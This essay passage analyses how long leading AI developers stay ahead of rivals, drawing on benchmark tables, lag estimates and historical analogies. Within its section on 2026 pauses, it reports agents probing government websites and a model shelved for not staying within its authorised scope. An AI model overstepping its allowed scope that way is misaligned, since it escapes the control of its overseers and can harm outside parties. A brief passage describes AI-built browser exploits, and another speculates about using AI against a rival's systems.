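These figures count models, so a model's run ends when its own developer releases a better one, even if no rival has caught up. The lead in time lasts until *another* developer reaches the same level. The table gives this lead for several recent models, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and the release dates. The scores from September 2026 onwards come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the last row also relies on Mowshowitz's report in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2.

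| Leading model | Released | ECI | First rival to match it | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 155 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 158 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 weeks |
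| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 169 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | About 1 week |

The median of these leads is nine weeks. A developer can stay in first place much longer by releasing successive leading models. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four models in a row, although Anthropic matched each of the first three within three months.

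The fourth, GPT-5.5 Pro, is missing from the table because its lead depends on the edition of the scores. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, which would make OpenAI's lead just under seven weeks. A later Epoch AI table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0, so on those scores Anthropic had not quite caught up.

### Points, weeks and margins of error

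At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, a two-point gap corresponds to about seven weeks of progress. A four-month lag corresponds to five points, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The 0.3-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 corresponds to about a week.

Epoch AI's uncertainty about each score is far larger than that. Its range is 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158 to 169 for Fable 5, so each covers around nine months of progress. But two models with overlapping ranges can still have a clear order, because they share part of the error. For example, if Epoch AI has misjudged how hard the hardest benchmarks are, the scores of all the leading models will be off in the same direction.

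In November 2026, Epoch AI began calculating the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance against Claude Opus 5.5. When Astra was released, it scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's score has since been revised to 169, and that three-point change is larger than its original two-point lead.

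The leader also depends on the kind of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, splits the index by field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI, but each led another ranking. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but found it bad at software engineering.

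Topping a ranking also shows only that a model did better than the others ranked. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that top the ECI, tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How far behind the followers are

Most leading models are closed, meaning that customers can use them but only the developer has the trained parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run and modify the model. Estimates of how far open-weight and Chinese models lag behind the leaders differ considerably:

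| Followers | Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, up to October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026 | One Useful Thing | An observer's judgement | 6 to 12 months |

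The first two rows come from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), the third from Epoch AI, and the last from the newsletter One Useful Thing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has estimated a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

The average Chinese lag is longer than the open-weight lag partly because it goes back to 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of nearly everyone, and a single 14-month gap raises the average. American companies also used to publish strong open-weight models, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. By mid-2026, according to One Useful Thing, all the open-weight models near the frontier were Chinese, so the two lags should now be similar.

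The method matters at least as much. A lag in months is usually the time since a leading model first reached the follower's present score. Leading scores rise in steps, weeks or months apart, so a tiny difference in the follower's score can make a large difference to the lag. Of two Chinese models from April 2026, GLM-5.1 scored 150.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7. The first American model above GLM-5.1's score was Gemini 3 Pro, which makes its lag 4.6 months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored just below GPT-5, which makes its lag 8.5 months. The two scores differ by about one point, well within the uncertainty of either.

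This calculation gives a lag of six months for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and seven for GLM-5.2, the best Chinese models in the same table. Both lags are close to the long-run average and show no sign that China caught up in the first half of 2026.

Edwards and Emberson also report that the open-weight gap averaged 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is more than the four-month lag implies. At 15 points a year, four months of progress is 5 points, and 8 points takes more than six months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. One likely reason for the mismatch is a burst of progress at the top, where the best score rose by almost 8 points in the five months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Such a jump widens the gap in points immediately, but it affects a lag measured by looking back in time only later. If this explains the mismatch, the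 four-month figure understates how long open-weight developers will need to reach the closed models of spring 2026.

Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the followers' models are. One Useful Thing warns that open-weight models do not always perform as well as their scores suggest, which may explain why its estimate is the longest. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests more easily than to the variety of real work.

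In an offline test, Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues report, though the same approach failed against Chrome. Until recently, building such attacks took rare expertise or special access to a leading model. GLM 5.3 was exploiting flaws that people had already found and fixed, whereas PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI sells only to approved security customers, found 81 serious Firefox flaws that nobody had known about.

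### Catching up with less compute

A follower rarely has as much compute as the leader, so how long it stays behind depends partly on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Researchers call this rate catch-up efficiency when they measure it from followers' models.

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, both multiply their compute by g each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of e each year. If the follower can use the same algorithms as the leader, it reaches the leader's level after

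T = ln R / ln(g·e) years

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which makes R about 7. The estimates of e above range from 1.5 to 10 a year, and Genewein and colleagues put it at about 3. The table shows the resulting lag if compute grows fivefold a year, as it recently has for the largest training runs, and if it grows 1.4-fold a year, as it would if spending levels off.

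| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year | Lag if compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 12 months | 32 months |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 17 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 9 months |

The lags in the last column are longer even though R is the same, as in the earlier example of a slowdown that hits all developers at once. The observed average Chinese lag of seven months falls within the range in the middle column, so a shortage of chips could account for the whole lag, even if Chinese developers knew everything their American rivals know. The calculation is rough because a country's chips are spread over many companies and uses. Chinese developers may also have more compute than official trade figures imply, since trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

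Epoch AI's tables also let readers directly compare models with nearly the same score. They include training compute estimates for some models, though those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Earlier model | Later model | ECI of each | Time between them | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142 and 142 | 3 months | 8-fold |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 147 and 148 | 6.6 months | 86-fold |
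| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 150 and 150 | 8.5 months | 7-fold |

The last pair implies a 15-fold gain per year, more than the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, and the other two imply gains of several thousandfold. Most of the difference in those two rows probably comes from the earlier model, which may have used far more compute than it needed. On these estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored three points lower. The training figures also exclude compute used for failed experiments, which a follower can skip once it knows what works. And a follower that trains on a leader's outputs benefits from compute that is counted only in the leader's total. So catch-up efficiency measured this way can be much higher than the rate at which the leader's own methods improve.

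### How knowledge reaches followers

The industry's oldest example of spillover, from Google to OpenAI, produced its present leaders. Google invented the main technologies behind modern AI, as *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes, but OpenAI turned them into ChatGPT, which took Google by surprise and gave OpenAI the lead in products.

Companies now publish less about their methods, but they still sell access to their models, and a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz lists a case of "massive fraudulent distillation" alongside a flaw that OpenAI fixed in its developer interface. He reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillation can begin only once a rival has access to the leader's model, and it mainly transfers what that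 model can already do. In the spillover model, it helps the follower close the gap but not overtake the leader.

Intruders can steal a developer's work before it is released. Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026, security testers broke into Anthropic's internal Slack workspace through weaknesses in other companies' software. A thief with the same access could have read the messages of people working on unreleased models.

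Falling prices spread a given capability to more users, though not necessarily to rival developers. Stewart reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model of November 2026, scores 57 on the index. This matches GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. Many more customers could afford in November what only well-funded ones could use in September, but the cheaper model came from the same company.

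Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are indirect evidence that know-how still gives a company an advantage. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had commercial reasons to say this, but the redactions also made METR's findings less convincing, in a year when Anthropic wanted to show that it was open to outside scrutiny. It probably would not have accepted this if it thought rivals already knew the redacted information or couldn't use it. The redactions also show that a leader can partly control spillover. In the spillover equation, keeping methods secret lowers s, so the gap settles at a higher level.

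### What keeps leaders ahead

Money and chips are necessary but have not been enough. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counted five companies in spring 2026 that could spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and judged that three of them, Google, xAI and Meta, were getting little from that spending. Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. xAI had built two giant data centres in record time, but used the first so little that it was handing it to Anthropic. Meta had leadership changes and internal dysfunction.

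The essay attributes the success of OpenAI and Anthropic to a feedback loop common in technology markets. Early success attracts investors, customers and talented staff, who bring further success. This loop began before AI could do much AI research, so a persistent lead is not by itself evidence that the leaders' AI is helping them build better AI.

The essay predicted that competitors would have a very hard time catching up, but warned against counting Google out. About half a year later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped the Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5.2 passed it in November. Google's lead was brief and on only one index, but it shows that a rich company can recover quickly from a poor year.

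Research feedback could make leads longer if a company keeps its best research tools private. Suppose two developers start level, and one improves by 29 points a year (the recent pace on Anthropic's internal index) while the other improves by 15. After a year, the faster one would be 14 points ahead, almost twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. A gap that large would be obvious in public scores, despite their uncertainty. No such gap had appeared by November 2026. Anthropic moved 5 points ahead of OpenAI on the ECI and kept that margin for about a week.

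One reason may be that the tools do not stay in-house. Engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch, so Anthropic's product was speeding up a competitor's research. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to be rated "High" by the company for the ability to improve AI systems. A developer that sells such a model earns money for more compute but also helps the research of its customers, some of whom may be building AI too.

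### Unreleased models

Public rankings show only what companies have released or announced. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released, in addition to the three recent internal models in METR's assessment. Keeping models internal is therefore older than the current race.

A developer that uses a model for two months before releasing it has a hidden lead. At 29 points a year, two months of progress is almost 5 points, about Fable 5.2's margin over GPT-6 Astra. If every company waits two months, the public ranking matches the true one, but two months late. If one company waits four months because it tests for longer, the public ranking understates its position.

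A partial release can create a similar lead for chosen customers. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair software flaws before the public got the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but the increase is a plausible example of how much an organisation can do with a lead of a few weeks when the gap in ability is large enough.

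Companies can also claim a lead before others can test it. When Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index in late October, Google had announced the model but outsiders could not yet use it.

### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed down or held back models in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents probed government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

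If pauses made developers lose their rank, OpenAI should have fallen behind. The table ranks the leading companies around that time. The September ranking comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which later revised its index, so only the order is comparable.

| Date | ECI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Late October | OpenAI first | Google first |
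| 9 November, after Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| 17 November, after GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic and OpenAI level | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

OpenAI lost ground in October and early November, and releasing GPT-6.1 Astra might have prevented that. But by 17 November it was back in second place on Artificial Analysis and level with Anthropic on the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra came about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and scored 5 points higher on the ECI, compared with a gain of about 3 points at the usual pace. Meta dropped out of the top three, but Google's new models might have pushed it down even without a delay.

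Such short pauses are unlikely to have a visible effect. At 15 points a year, a developer that stops completely loses 0.6 points of progress in two weeks and 1.25 in a month. A company two points ahead would have to stop for seven weeks, while its rivals carried on, before it lost first place. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, and Anthropic restricted its own training at around the same time. The rankings show that a developer can pause for weeks, skip a planned release and still be among the leaders two months later. However, nobody knows how far OpenAI would have got without the interruptions, so the rankings can't show that pausing had no effect on its progress.

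Governments can also delay models. One Useful Thing mentions interventions that temporarily stopped access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, affecting both leading companies. A restriction on every leader mainly helps the developers behind them, unless it also applies to those developers.

### Users and revenue

The company with the best scores is not always the one that grows fastest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in May 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. OpenAI's models had led the ECI for most of the preceding year. But Anthropic had the most popular coding tools, and *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders around the turn of the year that it was ahead "in the areas that mattered". The essay also cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1%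 of respondents chose Google's Gemini as their preferred coding tool.

Individual users make similar choices. In early December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model but was less useful in many ways than its intelligence would suggest. He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks below it on the Artificial Analysis index. Price also affects these choices. OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, and its models offer most of the best combinations of score and cost on the index.

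Revenue matters for the capability race mainly because it pays for compute. If a company has a third of its rival's revenue but grows tenfold a year while the rival grows 3.5-fold, it catches up in about a year. It can then afford more chips than its rival and fund data centres that take years to build, even if its models have never been the most capable. A nine-week lead in capability, by contrast, may be too short to win many customers away from competitors.

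## Leaders and followers in earlier technologies

Companies and countries that led earlier technologies have had to defend their leads through long slowdowns, which no AI developer has yet had to do. Some also saw a new technology replace the one they were best at. Their history is evidence about what happens to a lead, but it is little help in forecasting the shape of AI's growth, which has different causes.

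### How market pioneers fared

In business research, a first mover or pioneer is the company that first sells a new kind of product, even if a rival soon sells a better one. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces a pioneer's advantages to three sources: better technology, control of scarce assets, and the cost to buyers of switching to a rival. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) adds network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. But followers can copy the pioneer's work cheaply and wait to see what customers want. They may also enter with a newer technology while the pioneer is slow to change.

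Early studies found large rewards for pioneers. Many used PIMS, a database in which businesses described themselves and 52% claimed to be pioneers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, samples of pioneers included many followers that had entered after the real leader failed.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 36 product categories, from sewing machines to personal computers, using articles and books written while each market was developing. In each category, they identified the pioneer, which was the first company to sell, and the "early leader", which had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. On average, the early leader entered 13 years after the pioneer.

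| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader when studied | 11% | 53% |

"Failed" means the brand stopped selling in that category, so a failed pioneer counts as having zero market share. The 19 survivors had an average share of 19%. Including the 17 failures lowers the average to 10%, compared with about 30% in the earlier studies. Leaving out failures therefore explains about half the difference. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest to earlier researchers misidentifying the pioneers, since the early leaders' 28% is close to what those researchers reported for pioneers.

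The choice of categories probably favoured pioneers, because it included markets with famous ones and left out products that never caught on. The results also depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis count 3M as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a follower, but Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the number of pioneers still leading from four in 36 to five, or 14%.

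Even an accurate comparison of pioneers and later entrants can't show that timing caused the result, because a capable company may enter early and also succeed for other reasons. In one of the older studies, pioneers had a 29% market share, but after controlling for product quality, price and advertising, the estimated effect of pioneering was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Starting early may have contributed to product quality, though, so the adjustment could remove part of the real advantage.

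A lead in market share also doesn't guarantee higher profits. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. An AI developer that needs early profits to pay for its next data centre might accept lower profits later.

Pioneers do worst where technology changes quickly. In Golder and Tellis's data, 67% of pioneers in durable goods such as video recorders failed, compared with 28% in non-durable goods such as chewing gum. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers have lower market shares and fail more often in markets where later entrants benefit from newer technology. Pioneers also do worse where buyers care mainly about quality, and better where buyers want variety. AI technology is improving rapidly and many buyers want the most capable model, so on this evidence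 it should be difficult to stay ahead in the AI market.

Copying was already getting faster before AI. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–1986. In another study, imitators could duplicate a patented product for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 after eight and a half months, and Epoch AI's speculative estimates put its training compute at about a seventh of GPT-5's.

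OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the early leaders more than the pioneers, since both were leading while AI sales were growing rapidly. That is encouraging for them, but early leaders succeeded largely by investing in production and marketing, which Google can do too. None of the 36 products, such as razors and dishwashers, did much to help its maker invent a better version. If a company's AI greatly speeds up the company's own research and is kept private, the pioneers' failure rate overstates the danger to the company's lead.

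### From propellers to jets

Aviation shows how leaders fare when the technology changes. Piston-engined propeller aircraft reached 755 km/h in 1939 and have since added only about 100 km/h. The Gloster Meteor, a British jet, reached 975 km/h in 1945. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set the current record of about 3,530 km/h in 1976. Its engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed, though *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls them ramjets.

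The final plateau came about because governments and airlines had little reason to pay for a faster aircraft that took off by itself, not because of a physical limit. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at over 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because a bomber had carried it into the air. AI progress could also level off because nobody wants to fund the next technology.

The record kept rising through the 1940s and 1950s, but not all the leading engine makers did well. During the Second World War, the American government gave much of its jet work to General Electric and Westinghouse, which built turbines, while Pratt & Whitney and Wright Aeronautical concentrated on the piston engines that the air forces urgently needed. Both piston companies therefore started late in jets. Pratt & Whitney caught up and later built the SR-71's engines, but Wright never established itself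 in jets and faded from the business.

Skill in the old technology handicapped both companies about equally, so it did not determine the outcome. It did delay the switch, because their piston engines were too valuable to neglect for an unproven alternative.

### Why a skilled leader may switch late

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models this delay for countries. Britain leads in manufacturing and the United States follows. The only other product is food, and a worker could produce the same amount of it in either country. Manufacturers improve with practice, but each gain is smaller than the last. What they learn spreads freely within their country but not across the border.

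At first, the leader's position strengthens itself. Britain makes only manufactured goods and the United States only food, so Britain gains all the experience in manufacturing. It also pays higher wages. Then a new technology appears that is better given equal experience, but nobody has experience with it yet. Suppose that British wages are three times American wages, that a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology, and that an American worker, with little practice, would make 2. With the new technology, a beginner in either country makes 4. If an American worker earns 1 a day and a British worker 3, the labour cost of each unit is:

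| | Old technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| United States | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. British manufacturers would more than double their costs by switching, so they stay with the old technology. American manufacturers can undercut them for the first time. As the Americans gain experience, their output per worker rises quickly, while British output per worker barely improves because the old technology is mature. British wages fall relative to American ones, so Britain can keep selling for a while. But once American workers produce more than British workers, the United States has taken the lead.

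A country can lose its technological lead even if none of its companies is short-sighted. British manufacturers may know from the start that the new technology will eventually replace the old one. Each still does better by waiting for others to switch first, because the knowledge those others gain will spread to everyone in the country. A government could get them to switch sooner by subsidising the change.

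This happens only if the wage gap is large, the new technology at first looks worse to experts in the old one, experience with the old technology helps little with the new one, and the new technology eventually becomes much better. In the example, if beginners could make 3 or fewer units a day with the new technology, American manufacturers couldn't undercut the British either, and nobody would have a reason to adopt it.

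The shape of the old technology's curve also matters. Brezis and colleagues note that if each technology approaches a ceiling and the next one surpasses it, the country that adopts the new technology is certain to overtake the leader. An old technology that improves logarithmically has no ceiling, so the follower is no longer certain to overtake, and can do so only if the new technology improves fast enough relative to the old one.

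The paper's main historical example is the Netherlands, which was richer than Britain in the 18th century and showed little interest in cotton spinning. Output per head in 1700 was about 50% higher in the Netherlands, but by 1820 it was about 14% higher in Britain. The pattern fits the model, though the two countries also differed in their wars, trade policy and natural resources. The paper suggested in 1993 that Japan might be about to overtake the United States in the same way. Japanese output per head, adjusted for prices, never passed the American level, so high wages don't make it inevitable that a leader will be overtaken.

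AI companies don't satisfy these conditions well. They hire from much the same pool of researchers, so there is no threefold wage gap between the leaders. Each company also keeps much of what it learns, so it can accept worse results for a time to gain experience with a new method. Economists who study competition between companies give a different reason why a leader might delay. A monopolist already profits from its old product, so it gains less from replacing it than a newcomer would from selling the replacement. If success is certain, the monopolist still innovates first to keep the newcomer out, but when success is uncertain, it may make less effort than its rivals.

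OpenAI, which had led with GPT-4, also introduced the largest recent change of method when it released the first reasoning models in 2024. Reasoning training starts from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, so the skills and chips that made GPT-4 were still useful. A method that needed neither would be a greater threat to today's leaders. Research feedback could protect them even then, if AI systems trained with the old method were good at developing the new one. But a follower could buy access to many of the same systems.

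### Intel and the cost of each chip generation

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made chips with the most advanced manufacturing processes. By 2020, only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States were left. (Counts vary with the definition of "most advanced".) Over the same period, the cost of building a leading factory rose from a few billion dollars to well over ten billion.

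Suppose each generation of a technology doubles the cost of competing, while the industry's income grows by only half. The number of companies the industry can support then falls by a quarter with each generation. An industry that starts with 24 companies can support about 10 after three generations and 3 after seven.

Intel survived but lost its lead in chip manufacturing. Around 2012, it was mass-producing chips with three-dimensional transistors, about three years before its main rivals. It planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but didn't reach high volumes until 2019, a year after TSMC began mass production of a comparable process, which it called 7-nanometre. In 2020, Intel announced that its next process was running about a year late. By then, TSMC had already moved on to its next generation. Intel went from about three years ahead to about a year behind in seven years, even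 though there were fewer competitors and entry had become more expensive.

Intel fell behind partly because it attempted too large a step, trying to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area using existing lithography (the process that prints patterns onto silicon) with repeated exposures. TSMC took smaller steps, and its large orders from phone makers paid for new factories and gave it practice. Intel had invested billions in ASML, the Dutch company developing extreme ultraviolet lithography, but it didn't start selling processors made this way until 2023, about four years after TSMC and Samsung began using the technology in production.

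Waiting to adopt a new technology can be sensible. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of several generations of lithography tools. Toolmakers that entered a new generation early failed if other companies' masks and light-sensitive coatings still had technical problems. The best time to switch therefore depended partly on suppliers the leader didn't control.

Leaders in chip making can also stay ahead for a long time. Samsung was repeatedly the first to enter new generations of memory chips. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that it earned high profits early in each generation, when competition was limited, and spent them on preparing for the next. Intel also had high profits, so money alone doesn't explain why Samsung kept its lead and Intel lost its own.

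The rising cost of each generation is the closest parallel with AI, where only about five companies can pay for a leading model. If capability starts to rise logarithmically, each equal gain will cost more than the last, and some of these companies may give up. The leader would then have fewer competitors, but a single one with a better process could still overtake it.

A bad generation probably does more lasting damage in chip making than in AI, because a chip company needs years to build a factory and learn to run it with few defects. By contrast, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released a stronger model within weeks of the planned date. Stealing a recipe for chips doesn't provide the machines or the staff's practical experience, whereas a stolen AI model works as soon as the thief has enough computers to run it. Better chips also contribute less to research on the next generation than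 better AI models do. Engineers use computers to design chips, but people still have to work out how to manufacture them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Much of the delay came from building reactors and producing plutonium, so the stolen American designs could only partly shorten it.

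The United States' four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give it lasting dominance. It had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet Union had a large army in Europe. Using the lead to stop the Soviet programme would probably have required a war. The American government instead proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The case therefore doesn't show whether the lead was too small to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, or whether the United States had such an advantage and chose not to use it.

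The United States also overestimated how long its lead would last. In July 1949, American intelligence analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

Later countries did not all move faster. The table compares how long each country took to go from an atomic bomb to a successful two-stage hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful.

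| Country | First atomic test | First successful two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 years |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 years |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 years |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 years |

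China went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in little more than a third of the time the United States took, while France took longer than any of the other early nuclear powers. Knowing that a weapon is possible evidently helps less than having the right people, materials and priorities. The United States was first to build both weapons, though its lead over the Soviet Union shrank from about four years for the atomic bomb to three for the hydrogen bomb.

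The explosive power of the largest nuclear bomb rose about 700-fold between Hiroshima and the American test of 1952, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one about five times as powerful as that. Neither country had much use for a larger bomb after that, because once each could destroy the other's cities, a lead in explosive power was worth little. AI capability could reach a similar point in some uses, but in others, such as finding flaws in software before an opponent does, a slight lead might still matter.

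AI developers also face espionage, and chips are a physical bottleneck somewhat like plutonium. But while the Soviet Union had to produce new material for every bomb, someone who steals a trained model can copy it in hours and run as many copies as the available chips allow. A successful theft could therefore remove most of the leader's capability lead almost at once, leaving only its advantage in computing power.

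The American stockpile of atomic bombs did not speed up the design of better ones, so the American lead did not widen by itself. AI systems that do research could help develop better AI, so a four-year monopoly on the best of them might widen the leader's advantage, if the leader could protect them from theft and had enough chips to run them. The leader could perhaps also use AI to disrupt a rival's computer systems, an option short of war that the United States did not have against the Soviet bomb programme.
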